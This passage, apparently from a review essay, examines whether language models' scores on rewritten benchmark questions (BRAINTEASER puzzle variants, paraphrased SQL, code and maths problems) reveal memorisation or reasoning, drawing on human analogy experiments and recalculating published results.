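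The fourth experiment tested whether students would make the connection unprompted. They memorised three stories, with the general's in the middle, in what they believed was a memory test, and then received the radiation problem. One group was told that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which one, and 11 of its 12 members (92%) found the solution. In the group that wasn't told this, 3 of 15 (20%) found it, and Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection.

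Forgetting doesn't explain the difference. The researchers divided the general's story into 43 short statements, and the two groups recalled averages of 32 and 34. In the fifth experiment, which left out the irrelevant stories, 43% of students found the solution before any hint and 76% had found it by the end.

The groups were small, but Pedone and colleagues (2001) describe a similar pattern across Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983. About 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it after reading the general's story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. The main obstacle was noticing that the story was relevant.

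The prompted group's success makes it unlikely that most of the unprompted group had memorised the story without understanding it, though the unprompted group's results alone could suggest that. Similarly, a model that fails a context variant might have a solution that it could adapt but has not connected to the new puzzle.

Solving the original problem oneself doesn't guarantee solving a variant either. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students tried to solve the general's problem before they saw the radiation problem. Of the 22 who thought of splitting the army, only 9 solved the radiation problem, even though the instructions had suggested using the first problem as a hint. The reasoner in the table passes every context variant only because it is idealised.

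How people learn a solution also affects whether they use it later. Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988) found in *Memory access* that people could be more likely to use stored information without being prompted when they had processed it in a similar way to the later problem. If something similar holds for language models, riddle pages might prepare a model unusually well for a riddle benchmark, because they already present the information as a problem and its solution.

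Experiments with language models give some support to the comparison with people. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, solved the radiation problem after receiving the general's story. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) tested how a hint affected GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and 199 business students. All of them read two stories, one about the radiation treatment and the other about sailors who believed that dolphins pushed people to shore, because only the sailors pushed to shore survived to report what had happened.

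Each participant or run of GPT-4 then received one of two business problems. The first was how to supply a factory when neither the roads nor the railway could carry everything. The solution was to split up the deliveries, as the doctor split up the rays. GPT-4 used this idea in 1 of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one, so its failures without the hint didn't mean that it was unable to use the story. The hint did little for the students, whose success rose from 6.3% to 8.7%.

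The second problem concerned a training course that looked successful because dissatisfied employees had dropped out. GPT-4 applied the right idea in 14 of 15 runs without any hint, but its answers didn't cite the dolphin story in any of them. The idea may have come from its training data, since statistics courses often teach survivorship bias, the error of judging only by the cases that remain. Every run included the stories, so the experiment can't show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded without them. GPT-4's reports of which story it had used were also unreliable. After the hint, they named the radiation story in 14 of the 15 runs where the dolphin story was the relevant one.

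One of BRAINTEASER's examples of memorisation also has more than one possible explanation. The models that Jiang and colleagues examined solved the puzzle about the dog and the frozen river in both its original wording and a reworded version. They failed the context variant, in which a man has to cross, although the answer was the same. One answer chosen was that he jumped half a mile. The researchers attribute this pattern to memorisation, but the models may have understood the first puzzle and failed to connect it with the second, or they may have found the second one harder. A hint that an earlier puzzle was relevant would help to tell these explanations apart.

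### Whether applying a learned trick is reasoning

Success on a context variant is also ambiguous, because a model that relies on a learned trick passes every form of the question. Researchers disagree about whether using such a trick in a new case should count as reasoning.

Nwadike and colleagues think that a model trained on many other examples of the same task may answer a new one correctly through comprehension rather than reasoning. They call this prior training task contamination. Because a correct answer looks the same either way, they recommend checking that the intermediate steps the model writes down are valid and reflect how it reached its answer. BRAINTEASER scores only the chosen option, so it provides no such evidence.

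Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that a standard that excludes learned patterns would also exclude most human intelligence. The essay replies to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argued that intelligence means doing "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems through analogy. Kilov responds that people usually do "more with more" by building up a large stock of specialised knowledge.

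Much of Kilov's evidence concerns the limits of expertise. Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than other people, but most of the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. In studies where four chess puzzles in a row had the same solution pattern, experts used it again on the fifth and missed a better move that less experienced players found. Gick and Holyoak saw a similar narrowing in their students. Of those who had not read a story, 28% suggested a way to protect the healthy tissue, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general's attack.

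This evidence that skilled people depend on learned patterns makes it hard to dismiss using them as cheating, but it doesn't show that using a pattern is the same as reasoning. Kilov mainly argues about what should count as intelligence, and accepts that experts sometimes carry a general principle from one field to another.

Stored methods can also help with tasks that need many steps. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, broke existing worked solutions into 32 million short entries, each pairing a smaller question with a procedure for answering it. They let models look up relevant entries while solving problems. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this worked better than looking up documents or complete solutions, and better than using the same amount of computation without the lookup. Some of the procedures were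 ways to reframe a problem, as is the trick in a lateral thinking puzzle.

The comparison is limited because the trick is almost the entire solution to a lateral thinking puzzle. A solver that already treats the weekday as a possible name has very little left to work out in the pilot question.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Jiang and colleagues designed BRAINTEASER to test whether a model can overcome a misleading assumption. A trick solver may never make that assumption, so its success is weak evidence of the ability, even if we accept Kilov's broad view of intelligence.

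How many puzzles a trick can solve also matters. "A weekday may be a name" solves the cowboy's puzzle and the pilot's, but not the barber's. "Check whether any word could mean something else" solves many more, and is close to a general method of reasoning. Context variants can't measure this, because each relies on the same misleading assumption as its original. Puzzles with unfamiliar tricks would test it better, as would edits that make the familiar trick give the wrong answer.

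## How language models scored on the BRAINTEASER variants

Jiang and colleagues expected a model that relied on memory to do well on the original puzzles and worse on the variants. In their first scores, from 2023, nearly every model instead did best on the context variants. Within about a year, GPT-4 and most entries in a public contest did worst on the context variants. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly useful as a test of the method.

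### The first results

Jiang and colleagues tested ten models zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. The strongest was ChatGPT as of May 2023. Six came from FlanT5 and T0, two families of models trained to follow instructions. The other three were versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, and two of these had extra training on commonsense knowledge.

The table shows instance accuracy for five of the models and for people. Instance accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly when each form is scored separately. Guessing gives about 25%.

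| | Sentence: original | Sentence: semantic | Sentence: context | Word: original | Word: semantic | Word: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| FlanT5 (11 billion parameters) | 33.5 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| T0PP (11 billion parameters) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 39.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.5 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 23.2 |
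| CAR (RoBERTa with added common sense) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 38.4 | 31.1 | 20.1 |
| People | 90.7 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

On sentence puzzles, all ten models scored highest on the context variants. On word puzzles, eight of them did, while ChatGPT and CAR scored highest on the originals. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all answered the same puzzles and a batch of easy context variants would have raised every model's score.

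Some of the differences are also small. ChatGPT solved 15 more context variants than originals among the 209 sentence puzzles, and seven fewer among the 164 word puzzles. When Jiang and colleagues added two to eight solved examples to the prompt, its overall accuracy on sentence puzzles varied between 59% and 64% with no clear trend, so the prompt alone could explain a gap of a few points. Still, in all five set-ups ChatGPT scored highest on the context variants of sentence puzzles and the originals of word puzzles.

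The human scores come from a small sample. Three annotators each answered 102 questions, and the percentages fit a set of 18 sentence puzzles and 16 word puzzles, each in three forms. That makes 54 human answers for each form of the sentence puzzles. The annotators got 51 right on the context variants and 49 right on the originals, so their higher score on the context variants reflects a difference of two answers.

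The annotators also seem to have seen all three forms of a puzzle in the same test, since they were told in the instructions for their next task that some puzzles were similar. Solving one form could have helped them with the next, while the models had no such help in the zero-shot runs.

### Why the context variants came out easiest

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the context variants are easier because they are less misleading than the originals. If so, rewriting alone raises scores on the variants, which could hide any advantage a model gets from having seen the originals in training.

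The weaker models' scores give this some support. T0PP scored close to chance on the original sentence puzzles, so it can't have been recalling many of their answers, yet it scored 11 points higher on the context variants. Something about those variants made them easier for a model with little or no stored knowledge to draw on. If rewriting alone would also have raised ChatGPT's score by 11 points, its actual rise of 7 points would leave room for an advantage of about 4 points on the originals from exposure to them. This is only an illustration, since the effect of rewriting differs between models, but it shows that ChatGPT's higher score on the context variants doesn't rule out recall.

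CAR fits the explanation less well. It scored 10.5% on the original sentence puzzles, far below guessing, so its added common sense drew it towards the distractors. If the context variants were much less misleading, CAR should have scored much higher on them, but it scored only 11.5%. The other RoBERTa model with added common sense did improve, from 35% to 45%. The context variants are probably easier for many models, but not less misleading for all of them.

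An experiment in the appendix gives slight evidence against recall. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on the riddles in RiddleSense and then tested it on BRAINTEASER. They warned that the two sets might overlap, because both came from similar websites. If the training had taught the model the answers to particular riddles, its score on the originals should have risen most. On sentence puzzles, its accuracy fell by about a point on the originals and rose by eight on the context variants. It apparently learned something more general than a list of answers, though the training was light and the model weak.

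### The evidence of recall

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models had memorised some puzzles, and gave two examples. One is the frozen river puzzle, but the models' answers to it have possible explanations besides memorisation (see the previous section).

The second example is the word puzzle "How do you spell COW in thirteen letters?", usually answered "see o double you". ChatGPT began its reply by saying that the question seemed to be a brain teaser, which the researchers took as a sign that it might have memorised the puzzle. But their standard prompt for ChatGPT asked it to "pick the best choice for the brain teaser". If they used that prompt here, ChatGPT may only have been repeating the instruction. Even without the prompt, it could have recognised the question as a brain teaser without having memorised the answer.

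The BRAINTEASER paper also argues from the scores that rewording confuses models on word puzzles. ChatGPT solved 56.1% of the originals but got both the original and the semantic variant right for only 43.9% of the puzzles, which means it solved 20 puzzles only in the original wording. However, the same table implies that it solved 14 only in the new wording. A model that depended on memorised wording should solve many puzzles only in the original wording and few only in the new one. The word puzzle counts are weak evidence of such dependence, and the counts for sentence puzzles are even closer, at 21 and 18.

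The largest FlanT5 model shows a much clearer imbalance on word puzzles, solving 23 only in the original wording and seven only in the new one. But it did slightly better on the context variants than on the originals. This counts against recall of wording as the explanation, because a model that had only memorised the old wording should have failed on the context variants too.

Faulty rewording could produce the same result. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024), Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues reviewed their contest entry's mistakes after the organisers released the answers. They found semantic variants in which an inaccurate synonym had changed the puzzle's meaning but the official answer had stayed the same. In some of these cases, their model detected a contradiction and chose "None of the above", which counted as an error. They also found ambiguous questions in all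 three forms. As contestants, they had a reason to blame the questions, and they did not report how many were faulty. But word puzzles often depend on one exact word, so rewording can easily damage them, and BRAINTEASER's quality check covered only a sample.

Many errors were unrelated to memory. When asked which animal has no wings but will fly, models chose an eagle over the correct answer, a caterpillar, presumably because flying suggests birds. Models can make this kind of mistake as easily on an original puzzle as on a variant.

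### What group accuracy adds

ChatGPT got all three forms right for 39.7% of the sentence puzzles, compared with about 60% or more for each form separately. Jiang and colleagues take drops like this as evidence that models don't follow a consistent line of reasoning. But ordinary mistakes also lower group accuracy, so to judge 39.7%, one needs to know what unrelated answers would give. If ChatGPT's success on each form had been independent of its success on the others, its expected group accuracy would have been:

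**0.608 × 0.593 × 0.679 = 0.245, or 24.5%**

ChatGPT could have scored at most 59.3%, its score on the hardest form, if its mistakes had overlapped as much as possible. Its actual score was a little under halfway between the score expected from unrelated answers and this maximum. ChatGPT was therefore much more consistent than a model with unrelated answers, but well short of perfectly consistent.

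Converting the published percentages to counts also shows how success on one form related to success on another. Of the 209 sentence puzzles, ChatGPT got both the original and the semantic variant right for 106, and all three forms right for 83. It solved 142 context variants in total, so 59 of these came from the 103 puzzles where it missed the original, the semantic variant or both.

| Sentence puzzles, ChatGPT | Puzzles | Context variant solved | Share |
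|---|---|---|---|
| Original and semantic variant both right | 106 | 83 | 78% |
| At least one of them wrong | 103 | 59 | 57% |

An answer solver, which has stored only the old solution, would pass the context variant about 25% of the time by guessing. ChatGPT passed it 78% of the time on the puzzles where stored answers would be expected to help. Most of its success on those puzzles must have involved some ability to handle a new setting, whether by reasoning, using a learned trick, or picking the option that resembled the old answer.

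ChatGPT solved the original and the semantic variant but failed the context variant for only 23 sentence puzzles, a pattern that Jiang and colleagues associate with memorisation. If it had memorised the answers to all 23 and guessed on the context variants, lucky guesses would have hidden some other memorised puzzles, and the number of memorised puzzles would be about 31, or 15% of the sentence puzzles. The same calculation for word puzzles gives about 32 of 164, or 20%. Both figures would be higher if memorised answers also helped with the new options, and lower if some of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

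The opposite pattern was more common. In the 59 cases in the second row of the table, ChatGPT solved the new puzzle after missing at least one version of the old one. Memorised answers can't explain this, but it could happen if the context variants were easier.

Results on the original and the semantic variant were much more closely linked. ChatGPT solved the semantic variant of a sentence puzzle 83% of the time when it had solved the original, and 22% of the time when it had missed the original. This is expected, because the two questions have identical options. A memorised answer would carry over from one to the other, but so would correct reasoning or an error caused by an attractive distractor. Agreement between the two forms is therefore almost no help in distinguishing recall from reasoning.

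### The SemEval contest

In January 2024, BRAINTEASER became a task in the SemEval competition. Jiang and colleagues, who organised it, counted 182 participants and 483 submissions. They released about 80% of the puzzles with their answers, 169 sentence puzzles and 132 word puzzles in all three forms, and let teams use any method. The test consisted of the remaining 40 sentence puzzles and 32 word puzzles, or 120 and 96 questions. (The organisers' own table lists 120 word questions, but *Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data* and Panagiotopoulos and colleagues both give 96, which fits the benchmark's total.)

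The following table shows some of the leading entries, with accuracy in per cent. "All three" is group accuracy.

| Entry | Puzzles | Method | Original | Semantic | Context | All three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelhak | Sentence | Small model, fine-tuned | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| HW-TSC | Sentence | GPT-4 with solved examples | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| BITS Pilani | Sentence | GPT-4 without examples | 97.5 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
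| Theo | Word | Not described | 100 | 100 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Zero_Shot_is_All_You_Need | Word | Prompted models without examples | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| MasonTigers | Word | Several prompted models combined | 96.9 | 96.9 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.9 |

No entry had a perfect overall score. The winner on sentence puzzles missed two of the 120 questions, and the two joint winners on word puzzles each missed one of the 96, all on context variants. The organisers' statement that the best systems "reach 100% accuracy on lateral thinking puzzles from the web" is true of the original puzzles and, in the best cases, of the semantic variants.

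On the published leaderboards, context variants were the hardest form, or tied for hardest, for 38 of the 48 sentence entries and 23 of the 37 word entries. The organisers give these shares as 80% and 70%, though the 70% seems to come from a slightly different count. Only five sentence entries did better on context variants than on both other forms, and none had an overall accuracy above 76%.

The test's small size is one reason for caution, since a single puzzle changes a score on one form by 2.5 points for sentence puzzles and 3.1 points for word puzzles. *Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data* describes an entry that solved 92.5% of the sentence puzzles in their original form and 87.5% in all three forms, a difference of two puzzles. The paper suggests that the model may rely on surface patterns.

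The gap between a model's scores on original puzzles and on their context variants can be unstable. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model several times, changing only two settings that control how large the adjustments to the model are. Two versions had the same overall accuracy on sentence puzzles, 81.7%, but one scored 85% on originals and 77.5% on context variants, while the other scored 80% and 85%. Using the gap to measure memorisation would lead to opposite conclusions about these two versions, even though they were trained on the same puzzles.

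The number of entries that scored lowest on context variants doesn't remove this problem. Every entry was tested on the same context variants, 40 for sentence puzzles and 32 for word puzzles, so a few difficult or faulty ones could have lowered nearly all the scores. Five of the top seven sentence entries solved 37 of the 40, which would fit that explanation. The entries also weren't all separate systems. One has the same name as the lead author of HW-TSC's paper, and its word puzzle scores are identical to HW-TSC's. Teams could also submit up to three times and keep their best overall result, which favours lucky scores when the test is small.

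Training on the released puzzles is another difference from 2023, and it matters because the organisers expected the same tricks to recur in the test. In one set of puzzles, the nut with no shell is a doughnut and the bell that makes no sound is a bluebell. A system that has learned to look for something that is a nut or bell in name only can use the same trick on a new puzzle. Training probably raised scores on every form. It may have raised them most on originals and semantic variants, because two-thirds of the training questions had a web riddle's own story and options, and only a third had a new setting.

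The clearest sign of such an effect comes from small fine-tuned models on word puzzles. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model, on the released word puzzles, and it solved 24 of the 32 originals and 18 of the context variants. A version first trained on more than 600 other language tasks solved 26 originals but only 13 context variants, a drop too large to blame on one or two odd questions. The organisers see overfitting and memorisation as risks here, meaning that a model learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. But the test puzzles weren't among the released ones, so any memorised answers must have come from somewhere else.

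Other riddle collections are a possible source. About a third of the teams that described their systems used outside data, including RiddleSense and riddles collected from the web. In their later work on RISCORE, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues removed RiddleSense questions that closely resembled any in BRAINTEASER, which cut their set from 1,021 questions to 720. Their automatic comparison may have removed some riddles that were similar but not the same, but the overlap seems considerable.

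The one entry that allows a direct comparison improved no more on the original puzzles than on their variants. In *Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data*, adding RiddleSense and a set of jokes to the training data helped the model solve one more original sentence puzzle, two more semantic variants and two more context variants. Leaked answers to the originals should not have helped this much with the context variants.

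Fine-tuning didn't always change which form of the puzzles a model did best on. RoBERTa-large did best on context variants without any training on the puzzles. After Panagiotopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned it, it still did best on the context variants of sentence puzzles, by a margin of one puzzle.

### GPT-4 on the whole benchmark

Training and a small test can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4 also showed it across the full set of 373 puzzles. Jiang and colleagues list GPT-4's scores in an appendix to their account of the contest. The table shows them alongside ChatGPT's, as percentages. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

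| | ChatGPT, sentence | GPT-4, sentence | ChatGPT, word | GPT-4, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 94.2 | 56.1 | 81.1 |
| Semantic variant | 59.3 | 90.0 | 52.4 | 75.6 |
| Context variant | 67.9 | 85.2 | 51.8 | 64.0 |
| All three | 39.7 | 77.5 | 29.3 | 49.4 |
| All three, if answers were independent | 24.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 39.3 |
| Context variant, when both others were right | 78 | 88 | 67 | 72 |
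| Context variant, otherwise | 57 | 64 | 40 | 47 |

GPT-4 scored 9 points lower on context variants than on originals for sentence puzzles, and 17 points lower for word puzzles. These gaps amount to 19 and 28 puzzles, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. For both puzzle types, its scores on semantic variants fell between its scores on the originals and the context variants, as they would if GPT-4 had memorised some exact wordings as well as some answers.

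GPT-4 scored higher on the original sentence puzzles than on their context variants, which is the strongest sign of recall in any of the BRAINTEASER results. Compared with ChatGPT, it gained 33 points on the originals and 17 on the context variants. Some of the larger gain could come from better reasoning, since a stronger model may no longer fall for the misleading assumptions that made the originals hard. But better reasoning would only raise the score on the originals to the level of the context variants. The higher score on the originals would still need another explanation, either that GPT-4 had been exposed to them or that the context variants are in some way harder for a strong model.

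Faulty questions could make the context variants harder. An ambiguous setting or a poor official answer would affect a model that solves nearly everything else more than one that fails a third of the puzzles anyway. The annotators judged 3% of the sampled context variants to be inconsistent with their originals, too few to account for 9 points, let alone 17. People also scored as well on the context variants as on the originals, or slightly better. Neither check covered much of the benchmark, so they make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

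GPT-4's lower score on the context variants is also surprising because it had drafted them itself, though annotators corrected the drafts.

The word puzzles give more reason to suspect memorisation. They depend on spelling, and language models process text in chunks of several letters, so they can't read the letters of a word directly. A model can avoid that difficulty on an old puzzle by recalling the answer. GPT-4's 17-point gap is what we would expect if it had recalled some of the original answers but had to work out the spelling in the context variants. The gap would also arise if the new words happened to be harder to spell out, which nobody has tested.

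GPT-4's group accuracy on sentence puzzles was nearly twice ChatGPT's, but most of the difference follows from its higher accuracy on each form of the puzzle. On both kinds of puzzle, each model's group accuracy was about 40% of the way from the score expected if its answers to the different forms were independent to the highest score possible given its accuracy on each form. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT, but its answers were no more consistent by this measure.

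The organisers don't describe how they prompted GPT-4, so it may have had different instructions from ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 85.4% overall on the contest's 32 word puzzles, compared with 73.6% on the whole set, so the contest puzzles seem to have been easier than average. Comparing the contest winners with ChatGPT's score on the whole benchmark therefore exaggerates the progress between them.

### Newer models

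The most recent scores by form come from the RISCORE experiments, which Panagiotopoulos and colleagues published in January 2025 but which used models from 2024 or earlier. With instructions to think step by step and no solved examples, the five models had these scores on the 40 sentence puzzles, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Semantic | Context | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 72.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
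| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The weakest of the five models had its best score on context variants and the strongest had its worst score on them, which matches the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4. But there were only 40 puzzles, so Llama 3 70B's five-point drop from originals to context variants amounts to two puzzles. The gap grew to 10 points when Panagiotopoulos and colleagues put two similar solved puzzles in the prompt, which raised the model's score to 85% on originals and 75% on context variants.

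Two explanations fit this tendency equally well. Stronger models may have memorised more riddles, or the context variants may include a fixed number of awkward questions that only matter once a model can solve the rest. Scores from models released in 2025 and 2026 might help decide between them, but none broken down by form seem to have been published. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) reports results for newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on a different dataset that is also called BRAINTEASER. That dataset consists of mathematics and logic puzzles, so its scores can't be compared with those for the 2023 benchmark.

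## Score differences on rewritten questions in mathematics, code and question answering

Researchers have also rewritten questions about databases, programs, mathematics and encyclopedia articles in similar ways to lateral thinking puzzles. They mostly don't know what the models were trained on, so here too a difference in scores between the original and rewritten questions may come from exposure to the originals or from the rewriting alone.

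GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI released in 2024, was an early attempt to control for difficulty. They had people write new school mathematics problems instead of rewriting those in GSM8K, and checked that the two sets matched on measures such as how often people solved them. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. Few later studies checked difficulty as carefully.

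### Paraphrased database questions

If memory causes the form gap, the gap should be larger on benchmarks that have been public for longer. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on four benchmarks in which a model translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A query counts as correct if it returns the right result.

GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, using the correct query and a description of the database. These are semantic variants because the correct query stays the same. Software then compared the grammatical structure of each paraphrase with that of the original and ranked the ten from closest (rank 1) to most distant (rank 10). Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and the largest Llama 3.1, answered both the original questions and the paraphrases.

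| Benchmark | Released | Accuracy on paraphrases, compared with originals | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Lower from rank 1, and by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8 to 10 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Lower from rank 4, in some cases by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8 to 10 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Lower from about rank 6, but by less than on Spider | −0.71 |
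| BIRD | May 2023 | About the same at every rank | −0.35 |

The last column is Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently accuracy falls as the paraphrases become more distant. Ten ranks make 45 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in which the more distant paraphrase scored higher, minus the number in which it scored lower, all divided by 45. A value of −1 means that accuracy fell at every step, whether by a little or a lot.

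The order of the benchmarks fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about the effect of age. Three of the four came out within 13 months of each other, so the comparison is between three old benchmarks and a newer one, BIRD. BIRD was also public before any of the six models appeared, so they may have been trained on it too. Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is only a correlation and that older benchmarks may differ in difficulty or style.

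They argue that a general weakness with paraphrases would have lowered scores similarly on all four benchmarks, but scores on BIRD, which has the most complex questions, hardly changed. However, the paraphrases may have made BIRD easier, because GPT-5 could see the correct query when writing them. One BIRD question asks about schools "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District", which the database stores as code 52 in a column called DOC. Several of the paraphrases ask for schools with a DOC value of 52, so the model being tested no longer has to match the description to the code.

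In another case, the original question is how many District Community Day Schools are active or closed in Alpine County, but all ten paraphrases refer to schools in general. Either the paraphrases changed the question, or the correct query also leaves out the type of school and so matches the paraphrases better than it matches the original.

Annotators checked 300 paraphrases of Spider questions and judged more than 85% equivalent in meaning to the originals. The rest could account for much of a 10-point fall in accuracy. They can't easily explain why accuracy kept falling with distance from the original question, since the share of faulty paraphrases was similar at ranks 1, 5 and 10. One Spider question asks which countries singers over 20 come from, but its eighth paraphrase asks how many countries they come from. A model that returned a count answered the paraphrase correctly, but Safarzadeh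 and colleagues list the case as a failure.

The drop in accuracy also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. With Llama 4 Maverick in place of GPT-5, three models lost between 6.2 and 8.0 points on Spider at rank 10, clearly less than with GPT-5. Accuracy still declined with distance, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-5's style. Further checks made it unlikely that sentence length or shared vocabulary was the main cause. None of the checks shows how a model that had never seen Spider would perform on the same paraphrases.

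The study therefore supports the claim that sensitivity to wording was greater on the three older benchmarks. Its design does not support the claim that BIRD is less contaminated, because models can still recall memorised answers when questions are paraphrased, as they did in Singh's experiment.

### New inputs for the same program

In software, one can change a question's answer without changing the underlying problem. For *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took automated tests from 14 Python projects and hid the value that each test expects. In each of the benchmark's 858 questions, the model reads a test with other files from the project and predicts the hidden value.

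A language model rewrote each question by choosing new inputs for the test and running the unchanged program to find the new output. The rewritten question is close to a context variant with very little new context. It isn't a semantic variant, because a memorised answer to the original is normally wrong for the new version.

Seven models answered both forms, first with exactly the files that the program uses and then with files that a keyword search had found. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first condition, and the fall in points for both:

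| Model | Original | New inputs | Fall with the exact files | Fall with searched files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 45.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4 | 58.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

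Wang and colleagues write that the score drops in the first condition confirm "that memorization contributes to LLM success". Their design can't confirm this, because they made the new versions harder on purpose. They instructed the rewriting model to design "a more complex test case" and to consider edge cases and different types of data. In the paper's own example, the new input contains invalid attributes, which the models failed to detect. The code is the same, but the model has to follow a different path through it. The researchers don't report checking whether the two forms are equally difficult.

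The last column is also hard to reconcile with recall. The average gap between the originals and the new inputs shrank from 5.4 points with the exact files to 1.2 with the less useful files supplied by the search. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.5 points on the originals and 7.2 on the new inputs. A model that has memorised a test's output doesn't need the project's files to produce it, so recall should have made accuracy fall less on the originals than on the new inputs, widening the gap.

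One would expect the gap to nearly disappear if the new inputs were harder to trace through the code, since that difficulty only matters when a model has the code. Recall is still possible, because the right files might also help a model recognise a test it has seen. But the comparison gives no positive evidence of recall, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss why the gap nearly disappeared.

### Mathematics problems with checked answers

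A rewritten problem needs a new answer, and that answer may be wrong. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with three earlier automatic rewriting methods. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty, the methods supplied correct reference answers for only 80%, 81% and 87% of the new problems. A model that solved every problem would lose up to 20 percentage points on such a set, and an evaluator might wrongly attribute the loss to memorisation.

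Zhou and colleagues removed this source of error by using formal proofs. One language model rewrote each problem with new numbers and, if the original had a story, a new story. Another model translated the new problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and a third searched for a proof of the answer. They kept only the problems whose proofs passed the check. Human auditors examined 600 of the results and found no faults.

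Proof checking doesn't establish that a rewritten question has a different answer from the original, though. In one of the paper's examples, the original question is how many cents each page costs if James pays $5 for two notebooks of 50 pages each. In the new version, a student pays $16 for four sketchbooks of 80 sheets each. The answer to both is 5, so a model that had memorised the original answer would pass.

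The method also selects for problems that the proof software can handle. It succeeded on 92% of the problems tried at MATH's easiest level, 34% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

Thirteen open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered about 200 problems at each MATH level, in both original and rewritten form. On the rewritten problems, Qwen2-1.5B's score fell by 21.1, 12.0 and 10.5 points on the three easiest levels, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell at every level, by as much as 15.1 points. Other models improved on some levels. In the examples the researchers inspected, the new wording was often clearer. One original question reads "What value of x will give the maximum value for" an expression, and some models might report the maximum itself. In the rewrite, the question is for what value of x the expression "attains its maximum value".

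The researchers then looked for features of a rewrite that predict a fall. For each problem, they averaged the change in accuracy over the models and correlated it with several measures:

| Feature of the rewritten problem | Correlation with the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference in wording from the original | −0.03 |
| Change in the problem's length | 0.00 |
| Change in the size of the numbers | 0.01 |
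| Change in the length of the solution | 0.10 |
| Length of the formal proof | 0.14 |
| Length of the new solution | 0.17 |

There is no sign that scores fell more where the wording had changed more, which one might expect if models depended on memorised wording. The test is weak, because the rewriting model had instructions to change every problem thoroughly. The small positive correlations suggest that some of the new problems were harder. Even a zero correlation wouldn't show that the two sets were equally difficult on average, since rewriting could make every problem a little harder regardless of its length.

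Zhou and colleagues describe the score changes as sensitivity to reformulation, which may partly reflect memorisation. They rightly stop short of a direct claim of contamination, which they say would require searching the training data. Their larger contribution is showing how much of an apparent score gap between question forms can come from bad answer keys.

### Real facts and invented ones

*MemoReason* (2026) changes the setting of a question but keeps its structure, much as a context variant does. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues took the introductions of 100 articles, mostly from Wikipedia and on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.

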